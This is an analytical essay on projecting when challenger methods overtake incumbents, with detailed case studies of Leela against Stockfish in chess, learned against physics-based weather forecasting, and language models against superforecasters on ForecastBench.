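A *self-play rating* comes from games between successive versions of Leela, on a scale where a player who moves at random has zero. In late March, Leela's self-play rating was about 4,000 when its rating against other engines was about 1,500. Anyone who had put the self-play figure on the same chart as Stockfish's 3,500 or so would have concluded that Leela was already far ahead. Laskos proposed a conversion:

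list rating = self-play rating / 2.5 − 150

The formula gives 1,650 for a self-play rating of 4,500, whereas Corbit put the equivalent at about 2,000. No fixed formula could have stayed accurate for long, because a new network can learn to beat its predecessor without getting much better against other opponents. On AlwaysHasIt's list, Leela gained 121 self-play points between networks 42000 and 42700 but only 5 against other engines. Conversely, in late May 2018 the user yanquis1972 pointed out that Leela's self-play rating had levelled off while its results against Stockfish were still improving.

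A *rating list* compares engines through many opponents, and Leela's rating depended on which ones it faced. In *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, Laskos reported 72 games in September 2018 against the three strongest conventional engines, in which Leela performed at 3,322. With the same network and computer, Leela performed at 3,137 against versions of those engines from about five years earlier, a difference of 185 points with a margin of error of 69.

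Branko Radovanovic suggested an explanation in the same thread. An engine that plays perfectly but crashes in a fifth of its games can never score more than 80 percent, so by the Elo formula it never appears more than 241 points better than its opponent, however weak. Leela's occasional gross blunders would have a similar, milder effect. A forecaster who estimated Leela's strength from games against weak engines would therefore have put the crossing with Stockfish too late.

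Matches between the two engines avoid these conversions, but they are infrequent and their results are noisy. Leela and Stockfish met in two TCEC superfinals in 2019 and three in 2020, too few for a trend line.

### Graphics cards against processors

Stockfish runs on a computer's main processor. Leela's network runs best on a graphics card, which can do thousands of simple multiplications at once. No machine is neutral between them, so whoever sets up the test decides how much of each kind of hardware the engines get, and that choice shifts one engine's trend line relative to the other's.

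AlwaysHasIt's list gives separate estimates for an ordinary home computer and for TCEC's equipment. The network that won the title in May 2019 appears on it, as does Stockfish 10:

| Engine | Home computer | TCEC equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Leela, title-winning network | 3,488 | 3,613 |
| Stockfish 10 | 3,570 | 3,595 |

Leela is 82 points behind in one column and 18 ahead in the other. The list's ratings may be off by about 40 points, so the 18-point lead is uncertain, but it fits the match result, which corresponds to a lead of about 24 points. So for someone with a good home computer, the trend lines had probably not crossed when Leela became champion.

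Differences between home computers mattered just as much. On Laskos's machine, which had a weak graphics card, a version of Leela that used only the processor scored 193 out of 200 against versions that used the card. On drmrboss's machine, Leela ran about three times as fast on the card as on the processor.

Whether even the modest forecast of 2,750 by 20 April was right depends on the hardware and thinking time Leela was given. In mid-April, Laskos thought Leela had probably reached that rating already, given a very strong graphics card and a minute per move. A match on a mid-range card suggested a rating between 2,550 and 2,600. The tester Guenther Simon, who doubled the thinking time to make up for a slow card, got results between about 2,240 and 2,285, roughly 500 points below the forecast.

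CCRL's rating of 2,651 in May probably came from a processor alone. Laskos tested a slightly later network on a mid-range graphics card that month and got between 2,943 and 3,091, depending on the time per move. At 8 points a day, the gap between the two testers' results equals five to eight weeks of progress.

Tournament organisers also change their equipment. For season 17, which Leela won, TCEC doubled the processor cores for conventional engines to 88 and gave the neural engines four new graphics cards. In later years, the choice of test still affected which engine came out ahead. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) ranked Leela first, with 3,610 points after 297 games, a month after Stockfish beat it in another TCEC superfinal.

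### Stockfish takes up a neural network

In August 2020 Stockfish's programmers added a neural network called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". The idea came from programmers of shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A move changes only one or two pieces, so the program can update most of the network's first calculations instead of redoing them. The network is also small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Stockfish could therefore keep its deep search and change only how it judged positions.

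Stockfish 12, released in September 2020, won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. In each pair, the engines played the same opening once from each side. The program still used the hand-written formula in some positions until July 2023, when the programmers removed it.

Stockfish retook the lead from Leela in July 2020 while still using the old formula, though the margin could have been luck. With the network, its advantage grew too large to attribute to chance. It won the 2021 superfinal by 56 to 44, about 2.4 standard errors above an even score, and beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5 in 2025.

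Whether the challenger overtook the incumbent depends on what the trend lines represent. If they represent the two programs, Leela drew level with Stockfish in early 2019, held the title twice and fell behind in 2020. If they represent ways of judging a position, learned networks overtook hand-written formulas and stayed ahead, and the clearest sign was that Stockfish adopted a learned network itself. If they represent ways of using a computer, a fast search with a small network has beaten a slower search with a large one since Stockfish made that change. Nobody needed to make these distinctions in 2018, because each program had its own method of evaluation and its own style of search. A forecaster who drew one line for Stockfish and another for neural networks had no way to show Stockfish adopting a neural network.

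Extended trend lines are unreliable after a crossing, even when they get the crossing roughly right, because the two methods do not improve independently. Stockfish is free and open-source, with many contributors, so its programmers could adopt a better method as soon as someone showed that it worked on a processor. They did so 15 months after Leela's first title. A maker of hard disks could not have switched its product to flash memory so easily.

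Leela's method changed as well. In 2022 its programmers switched to the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, and by late 2024 they were training most new networks on games that earlier versions had played, rather than on new self-play games. A single trend line for Leela from 2018 to 2026 would therefore cover several methods.

Stockfish has won every TCEC superfinal since July 2020. In the season that ended in April 2026, it beat Reckless, a newer engine, by 59 to 41, while Leela came third in the top division and missed the final. Leela came close in a shorter event, losing the TCEC Cup final of November 2026 to Stockfish by only 12.5 to 11.5, but it finished fifth in that year's rapid championship on Chess.com and ninth in the bullet championship.

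Fox's forecast for 2028 still has more than a year to go. It came true eight years early if a conventional engine is one that relies on fast, deep search, but if the term means an engine with hand-written chess knowledge, no such engine is still competing for the title.

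## Weather forecasting: a crossing the trend showed and its researchers doubted

Most of the people who doubted that Leela would catch Stockfish were members of chess forums, but in weather forecasting the doubters were the researchers who had built the leading challenger. In August 2020 they published a table of scores from which anyone could calculate a crossing date, and in the same paper they judged a crossing unlikely.

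### Physics-based and learned forecasts

The old method is the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid, and a supercomputer solves the equations of fluid flow and heat to calculate how the air at each point changes over many short time steps. Approximate formulas represent clouds and other processes too small for the grid. Before each forecast, ECMWF estimates the current state of the whole atmosphere, including places without measurements, by correcting an earlier short forecast with new observations. This estimate is called an *analysis*. HRES, the high-resolution version of the IFS, has had grid points about 9 km apart since 2016. Rasp, Dueben and colleagues (2020) report in *WeatherBench* that one ten-day forecast takes about an hour on a cluster of 11,664 processor cores.

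The new method is a neural network that learns from past weather. Researchers give it the state of the atmosphere at one time, have it predict the state some hours or days later, and adjust it to reduce the error. Most teams train on ERA5, ECMWF's hourly reconstruction of the weather since 1940. A trained network can produce a forecast in a minute or less on a single specialised chip.

Learned models still depend on physics models. ECMWF made ERA5 by running a 2016 version of the IFS and correcting it with observations, and most learned models start each forecast from an analysis that a physics model helped to produce. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by ECMWF researchers to remove this dependence with a network that predicts the weather directly from observations.

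### The usual score

The air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals (hPa), about half its value at sea level, at a height of roughly 5.5 km. The exact height varies from place to place, and a map of it shows the large-scale pattern of high and low pressure. Meteorologists usually multiply the height by the strength of gravity and call the result Z500. The standard score is the root-mean-square error,

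RMSE = √(average of w·(forecast − truth)²)

where the average covers every grid point on the globe and w gives each point a weight proportional to the area it represents. Dividing a Z500 error by 9.81 turns it into metres.

On the WeatherBench test, which covers 2017 and 2018, the IFS's three-day forecasts had an error of 154, or about 16 metres. Predicting the average for the calendar week, without using the current weather, gave an error of 816.

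### Learned models from 2018 to 2023

A trend line through the first studies, from 2018 and 2019, would mean little because their scores are on different metrics. Rasp and colleagues recount that one team forecast the real atmosphere on a 6-degree grid and could not beat a coarse physics model. Another forecast the output of simplified climate simulations, and a third covered only the northern hemisphere.

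In February 2020, WeatherBench gave researchers a common test and some simple baselines. A linear regression had an error of 693 at three days, and a small neural network had an error of 626. About a month later, Jonathan Weyn and colleagues published a network that scored 373 on the same test. In August, Rasp and Thuerey (2020) reduced the error to 268 in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations*.

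The next models came in 2022. *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) showed its model's scores only as curves. The scores were generally better than those of the main American physics model and a little worse than ECMWF's. In November, *Pangu-Weather* (Bi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reported the first learned model that beat the IFS on every variable tested. A month later, *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) reported Z500 errors about 7 to 14 percent below those of HRES, depending on how far ahead the forecast was.

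| Model | Published | Model grid | Test year | Learned model's error | IFS error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | February 2020 | 5.6° | 2017–18 | 626 | 154 |
| Weyn and colleagues | March 2020 | about 1.9° | 2017–18 | 373 | 154 |
| Rasp and Thuerey | August 2020 | 5.6° | 2017–18 | 268 | 154 |
| Keisler | February 2022 | 1° | 2020 | curves only | curves only |
| Pangu-Weather | November 2022 | 0.25° | 2018 | 134.5 | 152.8 |
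| GraphCast | December 2022 | 0.25° | 2020 | 126 | 139 |

Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast mainly on data from 2018, so its row uses a later comparison from *Learning to Advect* (2026). At the equator, grid points are more than 600 km apart on a 5.6-degree grid and about 28 km apart on a 0.25-degree grid. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023) reports that several more learned models scored well against HRES in 2023.

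### A hindcast from August 2020

A forecaster in August 2020 could have drawn a line through the two best learned models, at 373 and 268. On a logarithmic scale, the error had fallen by ln(373/268) = 0.331 in about five months, or 0.066 a month. The remaining gap to the IFS was ln(268/154) = 0.554. If the IFS stayed where it was, the lines would meet after

0.554 / 0.066 ≈ 8.4 months

which is late April 2021.

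Two points give no error bar, but a forecaster could borrow the 10 percent either way that Stephan Rasp suggests for his own charts, *Progress of AI-weather models over time*, which combine scores from different tests. If only the newer score had been 10 percent higher, the crossing would have moved to October 2021, and if it had been 10 percent lower, to January 2021. Shifting all three scores by 10 percent in the directions that delay the crossing gives January 2023. That margin is probably too wide here, since the three scores come from the same test, but it shows how sensitive the date is to the scores.

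The choice of scores affects the projected crossing as much as errors in the scores do. Rasp and Thuerey trained their best network, which scored 268, first on 150 years of simulated weather from a climate model and then on ERA5. The same network scored 314 when trained only on ERA5. Using 314 instead of 268 halves the rate at which the error falls, widens the gap and moves the crossing to May 2022.

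Adding earlier points can move the predicted crossing date either way. Including the small network at its publication date makes progress look faster, because its error of 626 was published only a month before Weyn's 373. But Rasp and colleagues offered that network as a starting point for others and had not tried to make it as good as possible. Similar networks had existed since 2018. If the forecaster instead uses 626 to estimate what such models could do in mid-2018, the fitted line is much flatter and reaches the IFS's error in May 2022.

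| Scores used | Projected crossing |
|---|---|
| 373 and 268 | April 2021 |
| Both, plus 626 dated February 2020 | December 2020 |
| Both, plus 626 dated mid-2018 | May 2022 |
| 373 and 314 (trained on ERA5 alone) | May 2022 |
| 373 and 268, all scores shifted by 10% to hasten the crossing | November 2020 |
| 373 and 268, all scores shifted by 10% to delay it | January 2023 |

Pangu-Weather appeared 27 months after Rasp and Thuerey's paper, so the two-point forecast was about a year and a half early. The wait was roughly three times as long as projected, about the same ratio as for the chess forecasts of August 2018. As the error fell from 268 to Pangu-Weather's 134.5, its natural log fell by an average of 0.026 a month, well under half the rate in the hindcast. A steady fall at that rate would have matched the IFS's error in about June 2022, between Keisler's near miss and the first clear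 win.

A forecaster who updated the trend in early 2022 could have become much too pessimistic. FourCastNet, a learned model on a 0.25-degree grid, was released at about the same time as Keisler's. Bi and colleagues give its five-day error as 484.5, compared with 333.7 for the IFS. Rasp and Thuerey's best five-day score had been 499, so the error had fallen by only 3 percent in a year and a half. At that rate the crossing was 19 years away. But FourCastNet's task was harder than that of Rasp and Thuerey's model, because it predicted the weather in much finer detail and reached five days by repeatedly using its own six-hour forecasts as input.

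### Why Rasp and Thuerey doubted it

Rasp and Thuerey wrote that the gap to the best physics models was "unlikely to be closed with a purely data-driven approach" because too little training data existed. They knew their own models' scores well and had run an experiment on what limited those scores.

Rasp and Thuerey trained networks for three-day forecasts on grids of 22.5, 11.25 and 5.6 degrees and otherwise kept the procedure the same. The error fell as the grid became finer, even when they scored every network on the coarsest grid. They then varied network size by giving each layer 16, 32, 64 or 128 channels. Channels are the separate sets of numbers that a layer calculates for each grid point, and each doubling roughly quadrupled the number of adjustable parameters. Larger networks made better forecasts, but the gains shrank and *overfitting* increased, meaning that the networks did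 better on the weather they had trained on than on new weather. They concluded that there was probably a ceiling on skill for a given amount of data.

The supply of training data looked small. As Rasp and colleagues had calculated, 40 years of hourly weather provides about 350,000 samples, but one hour's weather closely resembles the next. If a new situation arises once a day, there are only about 15,000 distinct samples. Pretraining on climate model output had helped forecasts five days ahead more than those three days ahead, which also suggested a shortage of real examples. But climate models of the time had grids of around 100 km, so a network could not learn to forecast at 10 km from their output.

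Other experts were also doubtful. Bi and colleagues quote earlier researchers who thought "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" before learned models could beat physics-based ones.

### What the experiment missed

Pangu-Weather was trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, almost the same years Rasp and Thuerey had used. The archive that seemed too small in 2020 was large enough for a network to beat the IFS. The main difference was that Rasp and Thuerey had averaged the weather onto 2,048 grid points, while Pangu-Weather used all 1,038,240 points of the full-resolution data, about 500 times as many.

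Rasp and Thuerey's best networks also forecast three or five days ahead in one step and predicted only a few quantities. The weather can develop in many ways over three days, so a network needs many examples to learn the average outcome. Keisler's network instead predicted 78 quantities at every grid point six hours ahead, then used its own output as the input for the next six hours. Over six hours, the weather at one place depends mostly on the weather nearby, so each global snapshot provides thousands of partly independent training examples. Counting one new situation a day therefore greatly underestimates the amount of data.

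Keisler found no sign of overfitting. The network performed equally well on its training data and on new weather, and its 6.7 million parameters took up 27 megabytes, compared with 2.1 terabytes of training data. It was only slightly larger than Rasp and Thuerey's network, so a lack of parameters had not been the main obstacle. Training took five and a half days on one graphics card and cost about $370.

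Rasp and Thuerey had also tried repeated short steps, but the errors compounded. The remedy is to train the network over several consecutive steps, so that it learns to handle its own errors. Weyn's team had done this for two steps, but Rasp and Thuerey thought it too computationally demanding for a network as large as theirs. Keisler trained over as many as twelve steps, using a newer graphics card with almost four times as much memory as theirs and a method that saved memory by recalculating intermediate results. Extending the two-point trend line did not require anyone to foresee these advances.

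It is still unclear which change mattered most. Keisler acknowledged not testing them one at a time. A six-hour step worked better for Keisler than a three-hour or twelve-hour one, while Bi and colleagues got better week-long forecasts from a 24-hour step, because errors had fewer steps in which to build up. But both teams modeled the atmosphere, including its vertical structure, in much more detail than Rasp and Thuerey did.

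The scaling experiment correctly measured a ceiling for one design on one coarse grid, much as the early Leela ratings had flattened for one small network. Each finer grid had also improved the results, which correctly suggested that further gains were possible. Rasp and Thuerey noticed this and left open whether the improvement would continue.

Their doubt was also partly about resolution. In the paper's conclusion, they wrote that there was unlikely to be enough data to challenge physics models at a resolution of 10 km, and no data-driven model has done that yet. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast won on a grid almost three times as coarse, as measured by a score that gives little weight to fine detail.

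### How the test conditions changed

To compare models fairly, researchers usually average all forecasts onto the same coarse grid before scoring them. This hardly changes the Z500 ranking, because pressure patterns are large and smooth, but it hides one of the incumbent's strengths, its finer grid. In *The rise of data-driven weather forecasting* (2023), ECMWF researchers ran the IFS at 28 km instead of its usual 9 km. The coarser version was clearly worse at predicting temperature about 1.5 km up two days ahead, but differed little at predicting Z500 six days ahead.

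The crossing date also depends on the resolution of the incumbent model. With a grid of about 210 km, the IFS had an error of 268 on the WeatherBench test, the same as Rasp and Thuerey's network. A forecaster who chose this version as the incumbent would have put the crossing in August 2020, but that version was a weak baseline because ECMWF had never tuned the IFS for such a coarse grid.

Some test years are easier to forecast than others, though the difference is small for most of these scores. In *Learning to Advect*, HRES had an error of 139 for 2020 and 141 for 2022, while GraphCast had 126 and 124. Comparing a learned model's score from one year with the incumbent's from another could still create or remove a lead of a few percent.

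Nobody can measure the height of the 500 hPa surface everywhere, so researchers score forecasts against an analysis. ERA5 differs slightly from the analysis that ECMWF makes for its daily forecasts. When forecasts are scored against ERA5, a learned model that starts from ERA5 has no initial error, but the IFS does because it starts from ECMWF's own analysis. Rasp and colleagues therefore scored the IFS against its own analysis in WeatherBench 2. The 2020 table did not, so its score of 154 probably overstated the IFS's error slightly.

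This choice may explain why two papers disagree about Pangu-Weather. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) gives one-day errors of 45.0 for Pangu-Weather and 41.2 for HRES, the physics model. *Learning to Advect* reverses the order, with 46.0 for Pangu-Weather and 48.6 for HRES in 2020. The two HRES figures are much closer at ten days, 809 and 805, as one would expect if the main difference was the error at the start. If so, Pangu-Weather's lead of 136 to 139 at three days in *Learning to Advect* is not firm evidence of a crossing, and GraphCast's lead is more convincing.

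ERA5 also contains information that a live forecaster would not have. An ERA5 analysis for midnight uses observations from up to nine hours later, compared with three hours for ECMWF's daily analysis. Lam and colleagues avoided the problem by starting GraphCast at times of day when both analyses used observations from no more than three hours later. Keisler made a rougher correction by treating each forecast as if it had started six hours later, so that a 72-hour forecast counted as a 66-hour one. According to Rasp and colleagues, the extra observations lowered GraphCast's errors by up to 5 percent, which is a large part of a lead of 7 to 14 percent.

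A fair test starts the learned model from the same analysis as the physics model. When ECMWF's researchers did this with Pangu-Weather, its forecasts for roughly the first four days were generally better than those it made from ERA5. So the learned models' success did not depend on data that arrived too late to use in a live forecast.

Researchers often compare a new learned model with old IFS forecasts, because a standard test needs a fixed year. Rasp notes that the HRES scores in his charts are typically about four years old. He considers this a small disadvantage to HRES, since its skill at upper levels had been roughly constant over that time. The delay could matter more when the old method is improving quickly.

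In the Pangu-Weather paper, the model's error at three days was 134.5, 12 percent lower than the IFS's 152.8. In the later comparison for 2020, its lead was 2 percent. Pangu-Weather's error was nearly the same, at 136, so almost all of the difference came from a lower IFS error. Different years, versions of the IFS and ways of processing its forecasts could all have contributed.

### Squared error and blurred forecasts

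Squared error penalises large misses heavily, so it can favour forecasts that are always somewhat wrong over forecasts that are sometimes badly wrong. Suppose the 500 hPa surface over a town will be either 100 metres above normal or 100 metres below, with equal chances. A forecaster who predicts one of the two is exactly right half the time and 200 metres off the other half, which gives an RMSE of 141 metres. A forecaster who always predicts a normal height, which never occurs, is 100 metres off every time and gets a lower RMSE of 100 metres.

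More generally, if the possible outcomes have mean m and variance V, a forecast f has an expected squared error of

V + (f − m)²

which is smallest when f equals the mean. Networks that learn by reducing squared error therefore drift towards the average of all the weather that might happen. Their maps become smoother the further ahead they look, and strong winds and heavy rain fade. In Rasp and Thuerey's five-day rain forecasts, no extreme events were left.

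Physics models can lower their error in the same way, without any learning. ECMWF also runs an *ensemble*, a set of 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. Averaging them gives a blurred map that no real atmosphere would produce. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* reports that ten days ahead, this average had a Z500 error of 622, compared with 809 for HRES and 748 for GraphCast. At that range, GraphCast had overtaken the single physics forecast but was far behind the ensemble average.

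Rasp's charts use three-day forecasts because blurring has little effect at that range. HRES and the ensemble average have about the same error there, so smoothing alone can't explain why a learned model beats HRES. Lam and colleagues tested this more directly by applying to each model the amount of blurring that lowered its error most, then comparing them again on 1,380 combinations of variable, height and forecast range. GraphCast's forecasts were better on 88 percent of them, down from 90 percent before the blurring, so blurring explains very little of its lead.

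GenCast, a later learned model that produces a set of distinct, sharp forecasts, shows how large the penalty for realism is. In *Learning to Advect*, a single GenCast forecast had a three-day error of 167 for 2020, worse than HRES at 139 and about 33 percent worse than GraphCast. Adding that point to the chart would make learned forecasting appear to have gone backwards by several years. Ensemble forecasts need a score that also rewards the right spread of outcomes, and Rasp and colleagues included one in WeatherBench 2.

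### Later crossings

Z500 was among the easier variables for a learned model. For rain, Rasp and colleagues used a score in their 2023 comparison that sorts each day into dry, light or heavy and penalises hedging between those categories. HRES was still the best model on that score, but the order reversed when they used squared error. Neither result is very reliable, because rainfall in ERA5 often differs from rain-gauge measurements.

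Learned models also trailed in some parts of the atmosphere. HRES beat GraphCast mostly in the stratosphere, which Lam and colleagues had given little weight in training. Leaving out the two highest levels raised GraphCast's share of statistically significant wins from 90 percent to 99.7 percent. ECMWF's researchers found that Pangu-Weather was much worse than the IFS over the central Arctic. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025) found that near the ground, GraphCast beat HRES on pressure, wind and temperature, but HRES beat Pangu-Weather on temperature.

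The strength of tropical storms has been even harder to predict. In a case study of Hurricane Laura in 2020, HRES predicted the time and place of landfall almost perfectly five days ahead. Pangu-Weather and GraphCast predicted the hurricane's path fairly well but underestimated its strength. This is only one storm, but later systems have also underestimated storm strength. Charts of track errors and wind speed errors would therefore give very different crossing dates for the same models.

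### ECMWF's own learned system

ECMWF built its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). ECMWF began issuing single AIFS forecasts operationally in February 2025, added an ensemble in July, and still runs the IFS alongside them.

ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that the AIFS has errors 5 to 15 percent lower than those of the IFS for most surface and upper-air variables, in forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its rain forecasts can be as good as IFS forecasts made up to a day later. It is substantially better at predicting where tropical cyclones will go, but it still tends to underestimate their intensity.

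The AIFS achieved this lead while the IFS was improving unusually fast. Upgrades at the end of 2024 gave ECMWF its largest gain in forecast skill in more than a decade. They reduced errors in the physics ensemble's forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground by 10 percent, which is about as large as the AIFS's lead. Comparing the AIFS with the IFS from before the upgrades could have roughly doubled the AIFS's apparent lead on those two variables.

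The AIFS also makes some kinds of large error less often. Haiden (2026), in slides for an ECMWF meeting, compared how often each ensemble made large temperature errors in five-day forecasts. Outside the tropics, the AIFS typically made 10 to 20 percent fewer in winter, and occasionally 50 percent fewer. Over Europe alone, it was not always better.

Results at individual weather stations are less favourable to the AI model. *AI and Physics-Based Weather Forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts at several thousand stations between July and November 2025. The raw IFS forecasts were substantially better at every range. Statistical correction for each model's usual errors greatly reduced the difference, and the IFS kept a clear advantage mainly at short ranges. Many users see only corrected forecasts, so the difference between the two methods is smaller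 for them than in the raw scores.

The AIFS works on a grid of about 31 km, compared with 9 km for the IFS, and ECMWF still regards the physics model as indispensable for fine detail and for processes linking the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. But the AIFS version that ECMWF released in May 2026 predicts ocean waves and snow cover better than the newest IFS does. HRES had duplicated one of the ensemble's forecasts, and ECMWF merged it into the ensemble in the same upgrade. Charts extended beyond that date will therefore need a different line for the physics model.

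## AI against expert human forecasters: a dated prediction that can be scored

Rasp and Thuerey published their weather scores without a crossing date, so anyone who wants a 2020 forecast of that date has to reconstruct it. In October 2025, three researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute published a live forecast of when large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would match the best human forecasters at giving probabilities for future events. They gave both a date and an interval.

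The incumbent here is a group of *superforecasters*, people who have done consistently well in forecasting tournaments on questions such as who will win an election. Karger, Bastani and colleagues recruited 39 of them to set a human standard for ForecastBench, a new public test described in their 2025 paper *ForecastBench*. Over nine days in 2024, each superforecaster answered 20 questions drawn at random from a set of 200. About halfway through, they could start reading and discussing one another's forecasts. For each question, the researchers scored the median forecast, which came from eight people on average and sometimes from only three.

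Every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the score for a forecast is the *Brier score*,

(f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

Half of the questions are *dataset questions*, which a program writes by filling in templates from regularly updated data. One asked whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One asked whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The overall score is the plain average of the scores on the two types.

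In the first results, the superforecasters scored 0.096, the median member of the public 0.121 and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Karger and colleagues also made an early attempt to project a crossing, using training computation rather than time. Their line through the models' scores reached the superforecasters' level at about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. The 95 percent interval ran from about 10²⁶ to almost 10²⁹, a factor of nearly 900, so the projection was of little use for predicting the year of the crossing.

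### The October 2025 forecast

By October 2025, most models had answered different questions from the superforecasters, and anyone can get a low Brier score on easy questions. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger therefore adjusted every score for question difficulty. For market questions, they measured difficulty by the squared error of the market price. For dataset questions, they estimated it with a statistical model that separates question difficulty from forecaster skill.

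On the adjusted scale, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 0.131. GPT-4.5, from February 2025, scored 0.101 and was the best model on the leaderboard. The superforecasters scored 0.081. They had answered only once, so their trend line was flat. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and Bastani and colleagues projected that they would match the superforecasters' score in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

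GPT-4.5 trailed the superforecasters by 0.020, a gap that would take 1.25 years to close at 0.016 a year. Counting from GPT-4.5's release gives a date of late May 2026, almost six months before the published one.

The reason is that the published line did not pass through GPT-4.5's score. A line that falls by 0.016 a year and reaches 0.081 in November 2026 was at about 0.108 in February 2025, so GPT-4.5 was about 0.007 better than the trend. GPT-4 was about 0.009 better than the same line, and other models in the fit were presumably worse than it. Fitting a line treats GPT-4.5's advantage as temporary, whereas Farmer and Lafond's random walk would start from GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 and keep the advantage. The fitted line was the more cautious choice, and it had some support because several newer models had joined the leaderboard since February and none had a better overall score.

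The choice of scale changes the date by a similar amount. A straight line through only GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 reaches a score of 0.081 in June 2026 on an ordinary scale and in October 2026 on a logarithmic one, where a straight line means that progress slows as the score approaches zero.

### How the overall date can come last

Bastani and colleagues also projected a date for each type of question.

| Questions | Best model | Improvement a year | Projected parity | 95% interval |
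|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | o3 | 0.020 | June 2026 | November 2025 – April 2027 |
| Market | GPT-4.5 | 0.015 | March 2026 | March 2025 – December 2028 |
| Overall | GPT-4.5 | 0.016 | November 2026 | December 2025 – January 2028 |

This looks like a mistake. The overall score is the average of the other two, so a model that matches the superforecasters on both types of question also matches them overall. With straight lines fitted to one set of models, the overall date would have to fall between March and June.

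But each line follows whichever models are best on its own type of question, and these were different models. Suppose the superforecasters score 0.10 on dataset questions and 0.06 on market questions, and two models score as follows:

| | Dataset | Market | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Model B | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Model A has caught up with expert forecasters on dataset questions and model B has on market questions, but both are still behind overall. The best average any single model achieves can't be better than the average of the best score on dataset questions and the best score on market questions, and is usually worse.

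The slopes also support this explanation. If the three lines had used the same models, the overall rate of improvement would have been the average of the partial rates, 0.0175 a year, but it was only 0.016. A developer could avoid the delay by sending dataset questions to one model and market questions to another. Such a hybrid would have reached parity in spring 2026, according to the published partial trends.

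### The results of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI systems matched them on dataset questions in May, and that a system from the company Cassi AI had become the first to rank above them on market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data, dates that crossing to 29 June.

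| Questions | Forecast | Reported | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | May 2026 | 1 month sooner |
| Market | March 2026 | late June 2026 | 3 months later |
| Overall | November 2026 | July 2026 ("likely parity") | 4 months sooner |

All three dates lie well inside their intervals. The forecast put the two partial crossings in the wrong order, as Christensen did with range and acceleration, but correctly put overall parity last.

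An interval of 25 months is easy to hit, but this forecast was more demanding than the one for solar panels because informed people expected quite different dates. Bastani and colleagues compared their date with two public guesses, 10 to 15 years from the statistician Nate Silver and 1 to 2 years from the economist Tyler Cowen. Four months later, the institute surveyed several groups on when AI would beat the superforecasters' score. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Beating a score is harder than matching it, so these years are not directly comparable with November 2026. Even so, the straight-line forecast was closer than those of most people asked.

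Someone watching the preliminary leaderboard, where new entries first appear and only dataset questions count, could have announced the dataset crossing too soon. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that four Google DeepMind models stood above the superforecasters there in March 2026, but three had slipped back by mid-April as more questions resolved. By July, 17 entries were above the human line on that leaderboard, which is much harder to attribute to luck on a few questions.

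### What "statistically indistinguishable" means

The institute based its claim of overall parity on p-values. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one, in a given direction, if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. It was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. None of these is below 0.05, the conventional threshold for calling a difference significant.

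A high p-value can mean that two forecasters are equally good, or that there is too little evidence to tell them apart. The human evidence is limited, because Dominus counts only 57 resolved market questions with superforecaster forecasts, and these carry half the weight in the overall score. On those questions the superforecasters beat the market price by 0.017, with a 95 percent interval from 0.002 to 0.035. That interval is wider than the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters in October 2025.

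"Indistinguishable" is also an earlier event than the one the trend line predicts. With a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, a challenger that is still behind becomes indistinguishable once the gap falls below 1.645 standard errors. The time between that date and the actual crossing is therefore

1.645 × (standard error of the gap) / (yearly rate of closing)

If the standard error were 0.005, models improving by 0.016 a year would become statistically indistinguishable from the experts about six months before they caught up. If it were 0.010, this would happen about a year before. Because a noisier test shows statistical parity sooner, a forecaster should score the crossing itself and treat statistical parity as a sign that it is near.

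Cassi's system was very close to matching the expert forecasters. Its p-value of 0.41 corresponds to a difference of about a quarter of a standard error, compared with about one standard error for the xAI and DeepMind entries. July 2026 is therefore a fair date for the lines to meet if Cassi's system counts as the challenger, and probably somewhat early if one of the others does.

To show that two forecasters are equally good, a researcher has to choose beforehand the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough data for the whole confidence interval for the difference to fit inside that margin. Nobody has done this for ForecastBench. The institute wrote only that its results fitted parity better than a lead for AI.

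### A human line from 2024

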